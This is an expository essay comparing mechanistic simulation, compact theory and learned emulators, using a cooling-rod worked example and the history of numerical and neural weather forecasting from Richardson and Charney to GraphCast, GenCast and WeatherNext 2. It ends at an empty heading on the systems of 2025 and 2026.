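# Simulation, Compact Theory and Learned Prediction in Weather, Fluids, Proteins and Brains, and What They Suggest About Advanced AI

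## Three ways to predict a physical system

Scientists have three main ways to predict how a physical system will behave. They can simulate it on a computer, applying the rules that govern its parts moment by moment. They can look for a short set of equations that captures the behaviour they care about and ignores the rest. Or they can fit a model to records of the system's past behaviour. Weather forecasting, fluid mechanics, protein science and neuroscience have used all three, sometimes as alternatives and sometimes together in one program. This history bears on whether very capable AI systems will predict the world through concepts that people can understand, or by a kind of imitation that nobody can follow.

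A *mechanistic simulation* computes a system's future by applying the rules that govern its parts, usually equations from physics. The computer starts with the system's present state, calculates its state a short interval later, and repeats the process from there. This gives the whole state of the system at every step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), such programs entered science through meteorology and nuclear physics just after the Second World War. The entry also notes that the output only approximates what the original equation implies, because a programmer has to divide a continuous equation into finite pieces before a computer can handle it.

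A *compact theory* is a short set of variables and equations that predicts some behaviour while leaving most detail out. Its variables form an *abstraction*, a description that has fewer variables than the system but still suffices for a stated set of predictions. For example, Tu, Rowley and colleagues (2013) point out in *On Dynamic Mode Decomposition* that a computer's record of a fluid flow may hold a million numbers, yet as few as three equations describe the main features of smooth flow past a cylinder.

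A *learned emulator* is a model fitted to data from a system, or from a simulator of it, to reproduce the result without solving the equations. During training, a fitting procedure takes pairs of earlier and later states and adjusts the model's internal numbers until each earlier state yields something close to the later one. The model can then make predictions from new states. Engineers also call it a surrogate, though Köhler (2026), in *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back*, a doctoral thesis from Munich, uses that word for any substitute that needs less computation, including a simplified set of equations or a simulation that stops early. The training data for the emulators Köhler studies usually come from the conventional simulator that the emulator is meant to replace.

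### A cooling rod

A thin rod has length 1 and diffusivity 1 (the number that sets how fast heat spreads), with both ends kept at temperature zero. The task is to predict how fast the rod cools as heat leaks out through its ends.

A simulation tracks the temperature at nine points inside the rod, 0.1 apart, in time steps of 0.001. At each step, the temperature at every point moves a little towards the average of its neighbours' temperatures. How far it moves depends on the diffusivity times the time step, divided by the square of the spacing, which is 0.1 here. The new temperature at a point is 0.8 times its old temperature plus 0.1 times that of each neighbour. If the rod starts with the smoothest possible profile, a single arch (half a sine wave) with a height of 1 in the middle, the middle point's neighbours are at 0.95106. After one step, the middle point is at 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.95106, or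 0.99021. The temperatures at all the other points shrink by the same factor, so the arch keeps its shape.

Lecture notes from the University of Texas at Austin derive the factor for a wave of any length as 1 − 4C sin²(kΔx/2), where C is the 0.1 just computed, Δx is the spacing and k grows as the wave gets shorter. The formula also shows that the method fails if the time step is too long, because the factor for short waves drops below −1 and these waves flip sign and grow at every step. For the rod, this happens at steps above about 0.005. With a step of 0.006, the roughest profile the nine points can hold, which alternates between warm and cold from one point to the next, grows by 34% per step. After twenty steps, a rounding error of that shape is about 350 times its original size, which would not happen in a real rod.

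The theory solves the same heat equation by hand. A single arch decays as exp(−π²t), where t is time, which is a factor of 0.99018 per step of 0.001. A profile with two arches decays four times as fast, and one with three arches nine times as fast. By time 0.2 the two-arch part of a profile has shrunk about 370 times more than the single arch, so almost any starting profile soon looks like the single arch. From then on, we can describe the rod by the height of the arch and predict it using the decay rate, π² or about 9.87. The rod has this short description because its rough patterns die out so early, but other systems may have short descriptions for other reasons. The simulation's code contains the numbers 0.8 and 0.1, but not π².

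The heat equation is itself a compact theory of a bar that has far more atoms than any computer could track. It relies on *coarse-graining*, which replaces many detailed variables with a few averaged ones, in this case temperatures. So whether a set of equations counts as a mechanism or a summary depends on the level of detail one starts from.

The emulator is learned from snapshots of the nine temperatures, without the heat equation. The simplest learned model is a 9 by 9 matrix of 81 numbers that multiplies one snapshot to give the next. Tu and colleagues describe the standard way to fit it. They put the earlier snapshots side by side in a table X and the later ones in a table Y, and compute A = YX⁺, where X⁺ is the pseudoinverse, the closest thing X has to an inverse. A is the matrix that turns X into Y with the least squared error. They then find A's eigenvectors, the temperature profiles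 that A only rescales, and its eigenvalues, the factors by which it rescales them.

If the snapshots come from the simulation and include nine independent profiles, the fit returns the simulation's rule, a matrix with 0.8 down the diagonal, 0.1 on either side and zeros elsewhere. Its largest eigenvalue is 0.99021, and the matching eigenvector is the single arch. Perfect measurements of a real rod would give 0.99018 instead. The negative logarithm of 0.99018, divided by the time step, is 9.87.

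So the fitted matrix contains the theory only implicitly. None of its 81 entries is the decay rate, and somebody has to know to look for the eigenvalues. Extracting them from a matrix is routine, and *Dynamic mode decomposition of noisy flow data* (2024) uses the same step to interpret the dynamics of a flow and predict it at any later time. There is no equivalent routine for a deep neural network, which stacks many nonlinear operations. Somebody had also decided beforehand that nine temperatures were the right things to record. Battleday and Gershman (2024), in *Artificial intelligence for science*, call fitting a function the "easy problem" once a scientist has chosen the inputs, the outputs and the score, and call arriving at those choices the "hard problem".

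### What the data leave open

Now suppose the snapshots all date from late in the cooling. Each shows the same arch, a little lower than before. The data then require only that the matrix multiply the arch by 0.99021, which makes nine equations for 81 unknowns. Infinitely many matrices pass. One of them multiplies every profile by 0.99021. The pseudoinverse picks another, because, as Tu and colleagues note, it settles an underdetermined fit by choosing the matrix with the smallest sum of squared entries. That matrix shrinks the arch correctly and sends every profile with no arch component straight to zero. More late snapshots, however many, would not separate the candidates. A rough profile does so at once:

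| Model of the rod | Factor per step, smoothest profile | Factor per step, roughest profile |
|---|---|---|
| Exact theory | 0.99018 | 0.450 |
| Simulation | 0.99021 | 0.610 |
| Matrix fitted to varied snapshots of the simulation | 0.99021 | 0.610 |
| Matrix fitted to late snapshots, smallest entries | 0.99021 | 0 |
| Matrix that multiplies everything by 0.99021 | 0.99021 | 0.990 |

Prediction for conditions outside the range of the training data is *extrapolation*. Here the data do not settle how it turns out. What settles it is the *inductive bias* of the fitting method, the kinds of solution it tends towards when the data allow several. A different bias gives a different result. Suppose the modeller builds in that heat passes only between neighbouring points, by the same rule everywhere and in both directions, and that none appears or vanishes on the way. One unknown is left, the weight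 on each neighbour, and a single pair of late snapshots fixes it at 0.1. The fitted rule then handles rough profiles exactly as the simulation does, without one rough profile in its training data. (This is human knowledge put in by hand, the kind that the computer scientist Richard Sutton has argued loses out in the long run to general methods with more computation.)

When it extrapolates, an emulator can be more accurate than the simulator that produced its training data. *Neural Emulator Superiority* (Koehler and Thuerey, 2025) proves this for several simple equations, including diffusion, by fitting a small local rule to a simulator's output on waves of one length and testing it on waves of other lengths against the exact solution. The same thing happens with the rod. An implicit simulator, which solves for all the new temperatures together and so stays stable at any step size, damps rough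 profiles too little. It multiplies the roughest profile by 0.719, when the exact factor is 0.450. A neighbour rule fitted only to that simulator's smooth arch gives 0.614, which is still too high but closer to the exact value, because the form of the rule happens to err less on rough profiles.

Koehler and Thuerey's results with neural networks were more mixed. On an equation for a drifting wave, they trained networks on single waves and tested them on mixtures. Only a convolutional network, which applies one local rule everywhere, generalized as well as the simple linear rule had. Transformers and Fourier neural operators, which combine information from the whole domain, generalized only to a limited extent. Koehler and Thuerey do not claim that the effect is guaranteed, and it weakens as the training simulator gets more accurate.

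### Accuracy, cost, extrapolation and intelligibility

Claims that one method beats another often run together four properties that can come apart.

A model's accuracy depends on what it is predicting and on the reference used to score it. Every model in the table is very accurate on the smooth arch, but even the simulation is far off on the roughest profile. The neighbour rule's 0.614 is closer to the truth than the implicit simulator's value, yet it counts as an error when that simulator is the reference. Koehler and Thuerey warn that benchmarks which use the training simulator as the reference can penalise the better emulator in this way.

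The simulation needs about 27 multiplications per step, or about 2,700 to reach time 0.1, while the theory needs a single exponential. The full matrix needs 81 multiplications per step, so it is slower than the simulation if it is fitted to snapshots 0.001 apart. But it can also be fitted to snapshots 0.1 apart, which is twenty times the longest step at which the simulation remains stable. It then reaches time 0.1 in one step, with 81 multiplications. Much of the speed of learned emulators comes from such long steps, although the training data must be computed first.

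The computation a simulation needs grows quickly as its grid gets finer. Halving the spacing in the rod doubles the number of points and, because of the stability limit, quadruples the number of steps, so the work increases eightfold. In a three-dimensional block, it increases 32-fold. Large simulations therefore leave out fine detail, but in most systems that detail affects what remains. Suppose a rule depends on the square of the velocity, and one grid cell contains air moving at 1 and air moving at 3. The average velocity is 2 and its square is 4, but the average of the squares is 5. A program that stores only averages needs a *closure*, a formula that supplies the missing 1 by standing in for the effect of unresolved detail on the resolved variables. Weather modellers call this a parameterisation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, considerations outside the theory can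 help set the numbers in such formulas, so a simulation "from physics" may contain much that is not derived from physics.

Köhler distinguishes two kinds of extrapolation, running an emulator for more steps than it took in training and starting it in unfamiliar states. Köhler notes that people often conflate them because a long run tends to drift into unfamiliar states anyway. Simulations can also fail in new conditions. If the rod melts, a program with a fixed diffusivity will keep calculating how a solid bar cools. But known equations give us a reason to expect success in new conditions, because the same equations have held in many other settings.

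A model is intelligible if people can trace its predictions to steps or concepts they understand, and *opaque* if they can't. An intelligible model can still be inaccurate. The easiest model in the table to understand, which multiplies everything by 0.99021, makes the worst predictions on rough profiles.

Knowing the equations behind a simulation does not make it transparent. The philosopher Paul Humphreys argues this in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2008), a reply to Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, who had argued that simulation raises few if any new philosophical problems. He calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements of the process that matter for knowing its result. It is *essentially* opaque if the person, given the kind of being they are, could not know them all. Humphreys considers most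 computational science essentially opaque, because no human or group of humans can follow so many operations. He borrows an example from the physicist Steven Weinberg, in which a computer that tracked every molecule in a glass of water would produce "a mountain of computer tape", and nobody would know how to find the turbulence or the temperature in it. The climate scientist Isaac Held, cited in American Scientist's *Approximating Reality* (2023), sees a tension between simulating, which aims to mimic as much as possible, and understanding, which comes from idealised models.

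Philosophers disagree about how much this should worry anyone. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek hold that a good record and sound methods around a program can justify trust in its results, even if no one can inspect how it works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this view with an earlier argument by John Symons and Jack Horner that software errors are not distributed as ordinary statistics assumes, and that a typical scientific program has too many possible paths to test them all. Their argument seems strongest when a program runs under new conditions, since its record is then least informative.

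Large simulations and large trained networks are also opaque in different ways. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Humphreys's earlier book, *Extending Ourselves*, mentions two sources of opacity: a computation may run too fast for people to follow, or there may be no explicit algorithm linking inputs to outputs. A large simulation of the rod is opaque only in the first way, since anyone can stop it at any step, pick a point and say why its temperature changed. In a large trained network, one can also inspect any single multiplication, but usually without knowing what the number stands for.

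Breiman's *Statistical Modeling* (2001) described a similar dispute between two cultures in statistics. The first assumes that a simple random process generated the data, estimates its parameters and draws conclusions from them. Breiman put 98% of statisticians in this group. The second treats the process as unknown and judges any algorithm, including a neural network, by how well it predicts new cases. Breiman had come to this second approach through years of consulting and wanted statisticians to use it far more. He argued that the simple models were easy to interpret, but that the conclusions described the model's mechanism rather than nature's, and that several such models could fit the same data equally well while giving different accounts of the process behind it.

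## Weather forecasting by solving equations

Weather forecasting is a long-running public test of mechanistic simulation, because forecasters can check every prediction against the weather a few days later. In 1904, the Norwegian scientist Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed working out the present state of the atmosphere from observations, then using the laws of physics to calculate the states that follow. Weather services still do this, although some now run trained models as well.

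### The steps of a forecast

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) receives about 800 million observations a day. About 60 million of them, mostly from satellites, pass quality control and become available to its forecasting system (Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues, 2026, *From space to forecast*). These are still too few to determine the state of the atmosphere directly. Satellites measure radiation, from which temperature and humidity have to be inferred. Observations are also unevenly spread, while a model needs a value everywhere. ECMWF's 2006 model already needed about 300 million numbers to describe a single moment (Lynch, 2007, *The origins of computer weather prediction and climate modeling*).

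*Data assimilation* fills the gaps by combining the observations with a recent short forecast. Suppose the forecast for one place is 10 °C, with a typical error of 1 degree, and a thermometer there reads 12 °C, with a typical error of 2 degrees. Weighting each value by the inverse of its squared error gives 10.4 °C. ECMWF's method, called 4D-Var, does something similar for the whole globe over a window of several hours. It searches for a starting state that keeps the model as close as possible to both the observations and the earlier forecast throughout the window, given the expected errors of each. A measurement at noon therefore also constrains the state upwind of the instrument at nine o'clock.

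The model then advances this state in short steps, like the simulation of the cooling rod. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) lists the equations: the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion on a rotating Earth, conservation of mass, the first law of thermodynamics and the ideal gas law. Together they determine how wind, pressure, density and temperature change. By 2015 the largest models solved them at about half a billion points per step.

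Thunderclouds and gusts are smaller than the cells of a global grid, so models use parameterisations to estimate their effects. A convection scheme, for example, takes the temperature and humidity in a column of cells and estimates how much air rises in clouds and how much rain falls. Bauer and colleagues note that such schemes depend critically on the grid, because deep convection fills only a small part of each cell. After ECMWF made fundamental changes to its convection scheme in 2026, showers that form over warm sea travelled further inland in its forecasts.

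Since the starting state is never exactly right, forecasters repeat the calculation from slightly different states and with small changes to the model's physics. The resulting set of forecasts, called an *ensemble forecast*, represents the range of possible outcomes. If 20 of 50 runs predict rain for a town, the chance of rain is about 40%. Forecasters test an ensemble by checking whether its spread matches the typical error of its average.

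### Richardson's forecast

When the English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson joined the British Meteorological Office in 1913, its forecasters searched an index of old weather maps for ones that resembled the current map, and assumed that the weather would develop as it had before. Richardson doubted that the atmosphere repeats itself closely enough for this to work. He pointed out that astronomers predict the positions of the planets very accurately without waiting for an earlier arrangement to recur. He wanted to forecast the weather in the same way, from equations.

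His scheme divided the atmosphere into columns of 3 degrees of longitude by 200 km, each with five layers, and described the air in each cell with seven numbers. He worked out one example by hand, for just two columns over central Europe, while serving with an ambulance unit in France during the First World War. His calculation, published in 1922, gave a pressure rise of 145 hectopascals (hPa) in six hours at a place where the barometer had hardly moved. That is more than the usual difference between a deep storm and a strong high.

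Lynch's chapter *Weather Prediction by Numerical Process*, which takes its title from Richardson's book, explains the error by comparing it to a tide. Someone on the shore sees the water rising at a metre per second as a wave comes in. If they assume that this continues for six hours, they will predict a tide of about 20 km. The atmosphere also has fast waves, called gravity waves, which travel at speeds comparable to the speed of sound. They are normally small because the large-scale winds and pressures nearly balance. Richardson's initial winds and pressures did not balance, so his equations produced large gravity waves. He calculated that the pressure was initially changing by about 0.7 pascals per second and multiplied that rate by six hours, although real air pressure can change that fast only briefly.

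Richardson blamed the initial winds and suggested smoothing the data. Lynch later tested this diagnosis by repeating the calculation on a computer with nearly the same equations, grid and data. The calculated pressure change was 145.4 hPa, almost exactly Richardson's figure. Lynch then applied a filter to the initial data that removes rapid oscillations, a step called initialisation, and the calculated change fell to −0.9 hPa. The filter alters the data only slightly, but its coordinated adjustments restore the balance between wind and pressure. This single case at one place is little evidence of how good Richardson's forecasts would have been in general, but it shows that his equations could give a sensible answer from his own observations.

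### Charney's simplified theory

Besides adjusting the data, there were two ways to deal with gravity waves. One was to take time steps short enough to follow them, which was hopeless by hand and difficult even on the first computers. In 1928 Richard Courant, Kurt Friedrichs and Hans Lewy had shown that a calculation of this kind becomes unstable if the fastest wave can cross more than about one grid cell per step. Charney, Fjørtoft and von Neumann (1950), in *Numerical Integration of the Barotropic Vorticity Equation*, put the speed of gravity waves at about 300 metres per second. That would have limited steps to 15 minutes or less, so a one-day forecast would have needed nearly 100, which they considered too many for their computer.

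The other way was to find equations that have no gravity waves as solutions. Jule Charney, who led a meteorology group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, did this by estimating the size of each term for motions on the scale of weather systems and dropping the ones that didn't matter there. In the simplest case, a single layer of air, what remains is the barotropic vorticity equation:

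d(ζ + f)/dt = 0

Here ζ is the vorticity, or local spin, of the air relative to the ground, f is the spin it has because the Earth rotates, and d/dt is the rate of change following the moving air. The total spin of each parcel of air therefore stays constant. In the northern hemisphere f increases towards the pole, so ζ must decrease as air moves north, which bends its path back south. This is why the equation can reproduce the large waves in the westerly winds.

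Each grid point needs only one number, the height at which the pressure is 500 hPa, where about half the atmosphere's mass lies below. At each step the program works out how the wind carries the spin around, then solves a second equation for the heights that match the new pattern of spin, which give the new winds. The theory leaves out moisture, heating and any change in wind direction with height. It also leaves out the baroclinic process, by which storms draw energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, so the equation can only move existing spin from place to place.

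In 1950 the group ran the calculation on ENIAC, an early electronic computer owned by the US Army. The grid had 19 by 16 points, about 736 km apart. Charney and colleagues began with one-hour time steps and found that steps of two or three hours gave practically the same forecasts. A 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours to compute, much of it spent handling punch cards. The four forecasts together required about a million multiplications and divisions.

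Charney and colleagues called the forecast for 5 January 1949 "uniformly poor" because it moved a storm over the United States too slowly and distorted its shape, but the forecasts for 30 and 31 January captured many of the large-scale changes. They attributed the errors partly to the coarse grid and partly to the missing baroclinic effects.

To score the forecasts objectively, Lynch (2008) repeated them in *The ENIAC Forecasts* using a *reanalysis*, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. The equation predicted the pattern of heights better than the heights themselves. By average error in height, a forecast of no change did about as well or better in three of the four cases. But on a score for the height gradients between places, which largely determine the winds, the equation's forecasts were clearly better in three cases.

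This was enough for practical use. Research groups soon built models with several layers that included the baroclinic effects, but for some years these performed worse than the single-layer equation. Lynch records that the United States used the single-layer model when regular operations began in 1958.

### The return to fuller equations

Charney expected his simplified equations to reach a limit, because they describe many smaller but important motions badly. In 1951 the German meteorologist Karl-Heinz Hinkelmann argued for going back to equations like Richardson's, now called the primitive equations, and controlling the gravity waves by balancing the initial data. By 1966 computers were fast enough, and the German and American weather services both adopted primitive-equation models that year. The American one-day forecasts improved at once. In 1972 the British service introduced a ten-level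 model with a detailed set of parameterisations. It produced the service's first useful forecasts of rain, which a theory without moisture could not have produced however accurately it was solved.

Most modern models combine initialisation with an implicit treatment of the terms that produce gravity waves. The implicit treatment in effect slows the fastest waves, which allows longer time steps. It makes those waves inaccurate, but they influence the weather so little that the errors barely affect the forecast.

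Finer grids still require much more computation. For the cooling rod, halving the spacing meant quartering the time step, because the limit came from diffusion. For wind and waves, the longest stable step is proportional to the spacing, so halving the spacing only halves the step. In three dimensions, this means eight times as many points and twice as many steps, or about 16 times the work. Implicit methods relax the stability limit, but accuracy still requires shorter steps on a finer grid. A 1 km grid would take about 700 times as much work as a 9 km grid, even with no extra vertical levels.

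The ENIAC grid had a spacing of 736 km and ECMWF's in 2006 had a spacing of 25 km, roughly a 30-fold refinement. Lynch estimates that computers became about ten billion times faster over the same period. Much of that speed went into covering the whole globe, adding 91 levels and calculating far more physics.

### Gains in skill

Forecasters often measure skill by the correlation between predicted and observed departures from normal in the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hPa. Bauer and colleagues treat a correlation above 60% as useful and one above 80% as highly accurate. By this measure, forecasts for three to ten days ahead have gained about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as good as a five-day forecast in 2005. According to ThatsMaths' *Weather Forecasts get Better and Better* (2020), one-week forecasts are as good as typical three-day forecasts were in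 1980.

Forecasts of temperature near the ground have also improved. Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* that the share of large errors in the ensemble's temperature forecasts fell from about 7% to 3% in twenty years. They saw no clear recent gain in the 500 hPa correlation, though, partly because some years are easier to forecast than others. By then, ECMWF's trained models were about a third of a day ahead of its physics-based model on upper-air scores.

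Better equations and finer grids account for only part of the improvement. Forecasts for the southern hemisphere, which has few weather stations, used to be much worse than those for the northern hemisphere. Bauer and colleagues show that the two converged after 1999, and they credit the new assimilation methods that made use of satellite data. They also describe an experiment on a poor six-day forecast for Europe in February 2014. The researchers suspected that the error had begun over the tropical East Pacific, where wind observations were scarce. When they reran the forecast and kept conditions in that region close to the actual weather, about half of the error over Europe disappeared.

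### Lorenz and the limit of prediction

Small errors in the starting state grow. Lorenz (1975) reviewed simulations with large models of the atmosphere and reported that these errors double every two to four days. If the doubling time were always three days, each halving of the initial error would extend the useful forecast by three days, and there would be no limit to how far ahead forecasts could reach. Edward Lorenz's three-equation chaos model of 1963 behaves this way.

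As Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* explains, Lorenz's stronger 1969 proposal concerned flows with motion at many scales, which the 1963 model does not represent. In such a flow, two nearly identical states may become as different as two randomly chosen ones within a fixed time, however small the initial difference.

Small eddies change faster than large ones, so errors in them grow quickly and then spread to larger eddies. Suppose an error takes a time T to spread to a weather system from eddies half its size. In one standard description of turbulence, in which energy falls off as the −5/3 power of wavenumber (the inverse of eddy size), each further halving in size adds only 0.63 times as much time as the one before. An error in the very smallest eddies therefore reaches the weather system in T × (1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + …), or about 2.7T. Beyond a certain point,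 observing ever smaller eddies adds almost nothing to how far ahead the weather can be forecast.

This depends on the spectrum. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* reports the main objection, that Lorenz emphasised the −5/3 law at the scale of weather systems, where theory and observation favour a −3 law. With a −3 law, every halving takes the same time, so the sum has no limit. Measured spectra do come close to −5/3 below a few hundred kilometres, so the argument may still apply at those scales. Durran and Gingrich (2014) raise a different doubt. In ensemble forecasts of two winter storms, the initial errors were largest at the longest wavelengths, which suggests that large-scale errors may often limit regional forecasts before errors from tiny eddies do.

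The two-week limit on forecasts, often credited to Lorenz's 1969 work, originally came from a five-day error-doubling time in a different 1960s model, according to *Revisiting Lorenz's and Lilly's Empirical Formulas for Predictability Estimates* (2024). It is better read as an estimate for day-to-day weather than as a law. Bauer and colleagues give limits of hours to days for small-scale events, one to two weeks for dangerous weather, about a month for large-scale patterns and about a season for global anomalies. The longer ranges depend on averaging, so a forecast can be right about a wet month without predicting which days will be wet.

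### Held on simulation and understanding

Climate models are closely related to weather models but simulate decades or centuries. Isaac Held argued in *The Gap between Simulation and Understanding in Climate Modeling* (2005) that improving these models does not by itself explain the climate. A comprehensive model contains so many interacting processes that its builders may not know which ones produce a given result. Held thought that to understand a complex system, we usually have to relate it to simpler ones and see what changes as we add or remove each source of complexity.

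Held also thinks that understanding the whole model matters in practice. He accepts that thorough testing is enough for some components, such as the calculation of radiation through clear air, which modellers can check against more detailed calculations. But researchers had not agreed on how to represent deep convection when he wrote, and he describes much of model development as engineering or even "tinkering". Many models, for example, produce a false second band of rain over the tropical East Pacific. Modellers who don't know which part of the convection scheme makes it worse have to look for a fix largely by trial and error. Weather models need tuning too. When ECMWF upgraded its system in 2024, it reduced the forecast errors assumed in data assimilation by a uniform 16%, as a compromise between conflicting test results.

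Held uses biology as his example of a better approach. Biologists learned a great deal about human cells by studying bacteria, fruit flies and mice, and they made faster progress because many of them studied the same few species. No similar series of simpler climates exists in nature, so climate scientists have to build one. One of Held's examples is an idealised planet with a uniform surface and no clouds, on which three convection schemes produced differently structured bands of tropical rain. Because the model contains so little else, researchers have a much better chance of finding out why the bands differ.

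Held's own candidate for the *E. coli* of climate science is a two-layer model based on simplified equations of the kind Charney developed. Weather services abandoned those equations because they were not accurate enough, but they still help explain how storms and jet streams work. Held admits that it is hard to get enough researchers to agree on a few simple models and spend years on them. He recommends elegance, by which he means making a model only as elaborate as it must be to capture one source of complexity.

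People who have to make decisions still need comprehensive models. Forecasters predicted Hurricane Sandy's unusual path eight days ahead in 2012, and a two-layer model could not have predicted how much rain a city would get. Held agrees. He writes that a useful simulation may need many details, that global warming is too important to wait for better theory, and that there may even be a case for building more comprehensive models. His 2016 talk was titled *Simulation vs. understanding*, which the second slide changed to "simulation AND understanding".

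His case is stronger for climate than for weather. A weather service can use a model it only partly understands, because it finds out every day how wrong its forecasts were. Nobody can check a projection for 2080 that way, so confidence in it has to depend much more on understanding why the model behaves as it does.

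## Weather forecasting by trained networks

Forecasters can also judge a model that contains no equations of motion, because they can check its forecasts against the weather every day. Since 2022, neural networks trained on past weather have overtaken physics-based models on most standard forecast scores, and weather services have begun to run them alongside the older models. Most of these networks learned from ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis of global weather over past decades.

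### GraphCast

Google DeepMind's GraphCast is now a historical example, but many later systems keep its basic design. *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) describes the weather at one moment by 227 numbers at each of 1,038,240 grid points, about 28 km apart at the equator. Five of the numbers describe conditions near the surface, and the rest give wind, temperature, humidity and similar quantities at 37 levels in the atmosphere. The network takes the current set of numbers and the set from six hours earlier, and predicts the set six hours ahead.

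A state contains about 236 million numbers, so a matrix like the one fitted to the cooling rod would need more than 10¹⁶ entries. The 39 years of training data contain about 57,000 six-hourly states, far too few to fit that many entries. GraphCast has 36.7 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), fewer than the values in a single state. It needs so few because it applies the same small networks everywhere on the globe, much as the rod's neighbour rule applied at every point.

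A forecast step begins with encoding, which moves the data from a latitude–longitude grid to a mesh of 40,962 points. The mesh points are spaced almost evenly over the globe, while the grid points crowd together near the poles. For each mesh point, a small network turns data from the surrounding grid points into 512 numbers. Nobody decides in advance what these numbers mean, although researchers have since found some recognisable weather patterns inside such models.

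The mesh points then exchange information in 16 rounds of *message passing*. Lines join neighbouring points, about 110 km apart, and longer lines join points up to about 7,000 km apart. In each round, a small network computes a message for every line from the numbers at its two ends. A second small network then uses the sum of the messages reaching each point to update that point's numbers. If the mesh had only its shortest lines, information could travel about 1,800 km in 16 rounds, but the fastest pressure waves cover about 6,500 km in six hours.

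Decoding returns the result to the grid. For each grid point, a final network converts numbers from the three surrounding mesh points into 227 changes, which the program adds to the current state. The new state becomes an input for the next step, and forty steps make a ten-day forecast. This takes less than a minute on one specialised chip. ECMWF's physics-based model needed about an hour on a large computer cluster, though it used a finer grid. The physics-based model's time steps are 450 seconds long, so 48 of them cover one GraphCast step.

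Lam and colleagues trained the network on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017, adjusting its parameters to reduce the average squared difference between its predictions and the reanalysis. The first 300,000 adjustments used errors from single-step predictions. The last 11,000 used errors from chains of steps, eventually covering three days, so the network also learned to predict from its own imperfect output. On weather from 2018, GraphCast had smaller errors than ECMWF's best single forecast for 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time. Most of the exceptions were in the stratosphere, which had very little weight in the training score.

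*Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues, 2023) reports that GraphCast has 5,417 lines of code and an American physics-based model of the atmosphere has 376,578. GraphCast's shorter code does not make it easier to understand, because almost everything it has learned about weather is in its parameters.

### Why squared error blurs a forecast

Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit either of two towns, and will drop 10 mm of rain on the one it hits and none on the other. A forecast of 10 mm for the first town has a squared error of either 0 or 100, which averages 50. A forecast of 5 mm always has a squared error of 25. Training on squared error therefore favours a forecast of 5 mm for both towns, even though neither will get that amount.

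The expected squared error of a forecast f is the variance of the outcome plus (f − m)², where m is the average of the possible outcomes. The forecast cannot change the variance, so the error is smallest when f = m. When a network forecasts this average at every grid point, a front that could be in any of several places becomes a smooth slope. The possible outcomes spread apart with time, so forecasts for later days are blurrier. Lam and colleagues found that training on longer chains of steps made GraphCast more accurate at long range and also increased the blurring.

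Blurring complicates the comparison with physics-based models, which produce sharp storms. If such a model puts a storm in the wrong place, it is penalised twice, once where it predicted the storm and once where the storm occurred. Lam and colleagues allowed for this by blurring each model's forecasts by the amount that minimised their error. GraphCast still did better on 88% of the combinations, so blurring explains little of its advantage.

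An average of possible states can still be a poor guide to the weather. If the wind is equally likely to blow at 10 metres per second from the east or the west, the average wind is zero. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) reports that GraphCast underestimates wind speeds for this reason. Simulations need closures because of the same problem.

### Diffusion models and the CRPS

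One solution is to have the network draw one possible future at random, and to run it many times to make an ensemble. GenCast, also from Google DeepMind, does this with a *diffusion model*, the kind of network behind many image generators. During training, the network receives a true weather state with random noise added, along with the two preceding states, and learns to remove the noise. To make a forecast, it starts from pure noise and refines it repeatedly until a weather state remains. The early refinements set a storm's rough position, and the later ones add detail that fits that position. Runs that start from different noise can place the storm in different positions.

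GenCast forecasts in 12-hour steps and takes about eight minutes to produce one 15-day forecast. Its individual forecasts stay sharp, while the average of 50 of them is blurry, like GraphCast's output. In a test on 2019 weather, Price and colleagues found that GenCast beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97.4% of 1,320 targets. The test started GenCast from ERA5 data, which is not available in time for real forecasts, but a version adapted to operational data kept this advantage.

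The other solution is to change the training score. The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) compares a whole range of forecasts with what happened:

CRPS = ∫ [F(z) − 1(z ≥ y)]² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the value will be z or less, y is the value that occurred, and 1(z ≥ y) is 1 when z is at least y and 0 otherwise. A lower score is better. For an ensemble, the score is the average distance between the members and the outcome, minus half the average distance between pairs of members. The first part rewards accuracy, and the second rewards spread among the members. A forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true probabilities.

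In the example of the two towns, the CRPS favours an ensemble that shows both possibilities:

| Forecast for the first town | Average squared error of one member | Average CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Every member predicts 10 mm | 50 | 5 |
| Every member predicts 5 mm | 25 | 5 |
| Each member predicts 0 or 10 mm at random | 50 | 2.5 |

Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, trained the network behind Google's WeatherNext 2 on this score. For each training example, the network made two forecasts with different random inputs. It doesn't refine each forecast repeatedly, so it produces a 15-day forecast in just under a minute, eight times faster than GenCast. Its CRPS was also better than GenCast's on 99.9% of targets, by 6.5% on average.

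The training score treats each place separately, so it does not directly measure whether the forecast is realistic across the whole map. An ensemble could give each of two neighbouring towns the right chance of rain but be wrong about how often it rains in both at once. WeatherNext 2 largely avoids this problem, probably because of how it uses randomness. A model outputs about 87 million numbers in one step, and all the variation in them comes from 32 random numbers that affect the calculation everywhere. Alet and colleagues suggest that, under this restriction, the easiest way to get each place right is to learn how places vary together. That would be an inductive bias from the network's design rather than a rule of physics. Some humidity forecasts still contain a faint honeycomb pattern that matches the network's internal mesh.

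### The systems of 2025 and 2026

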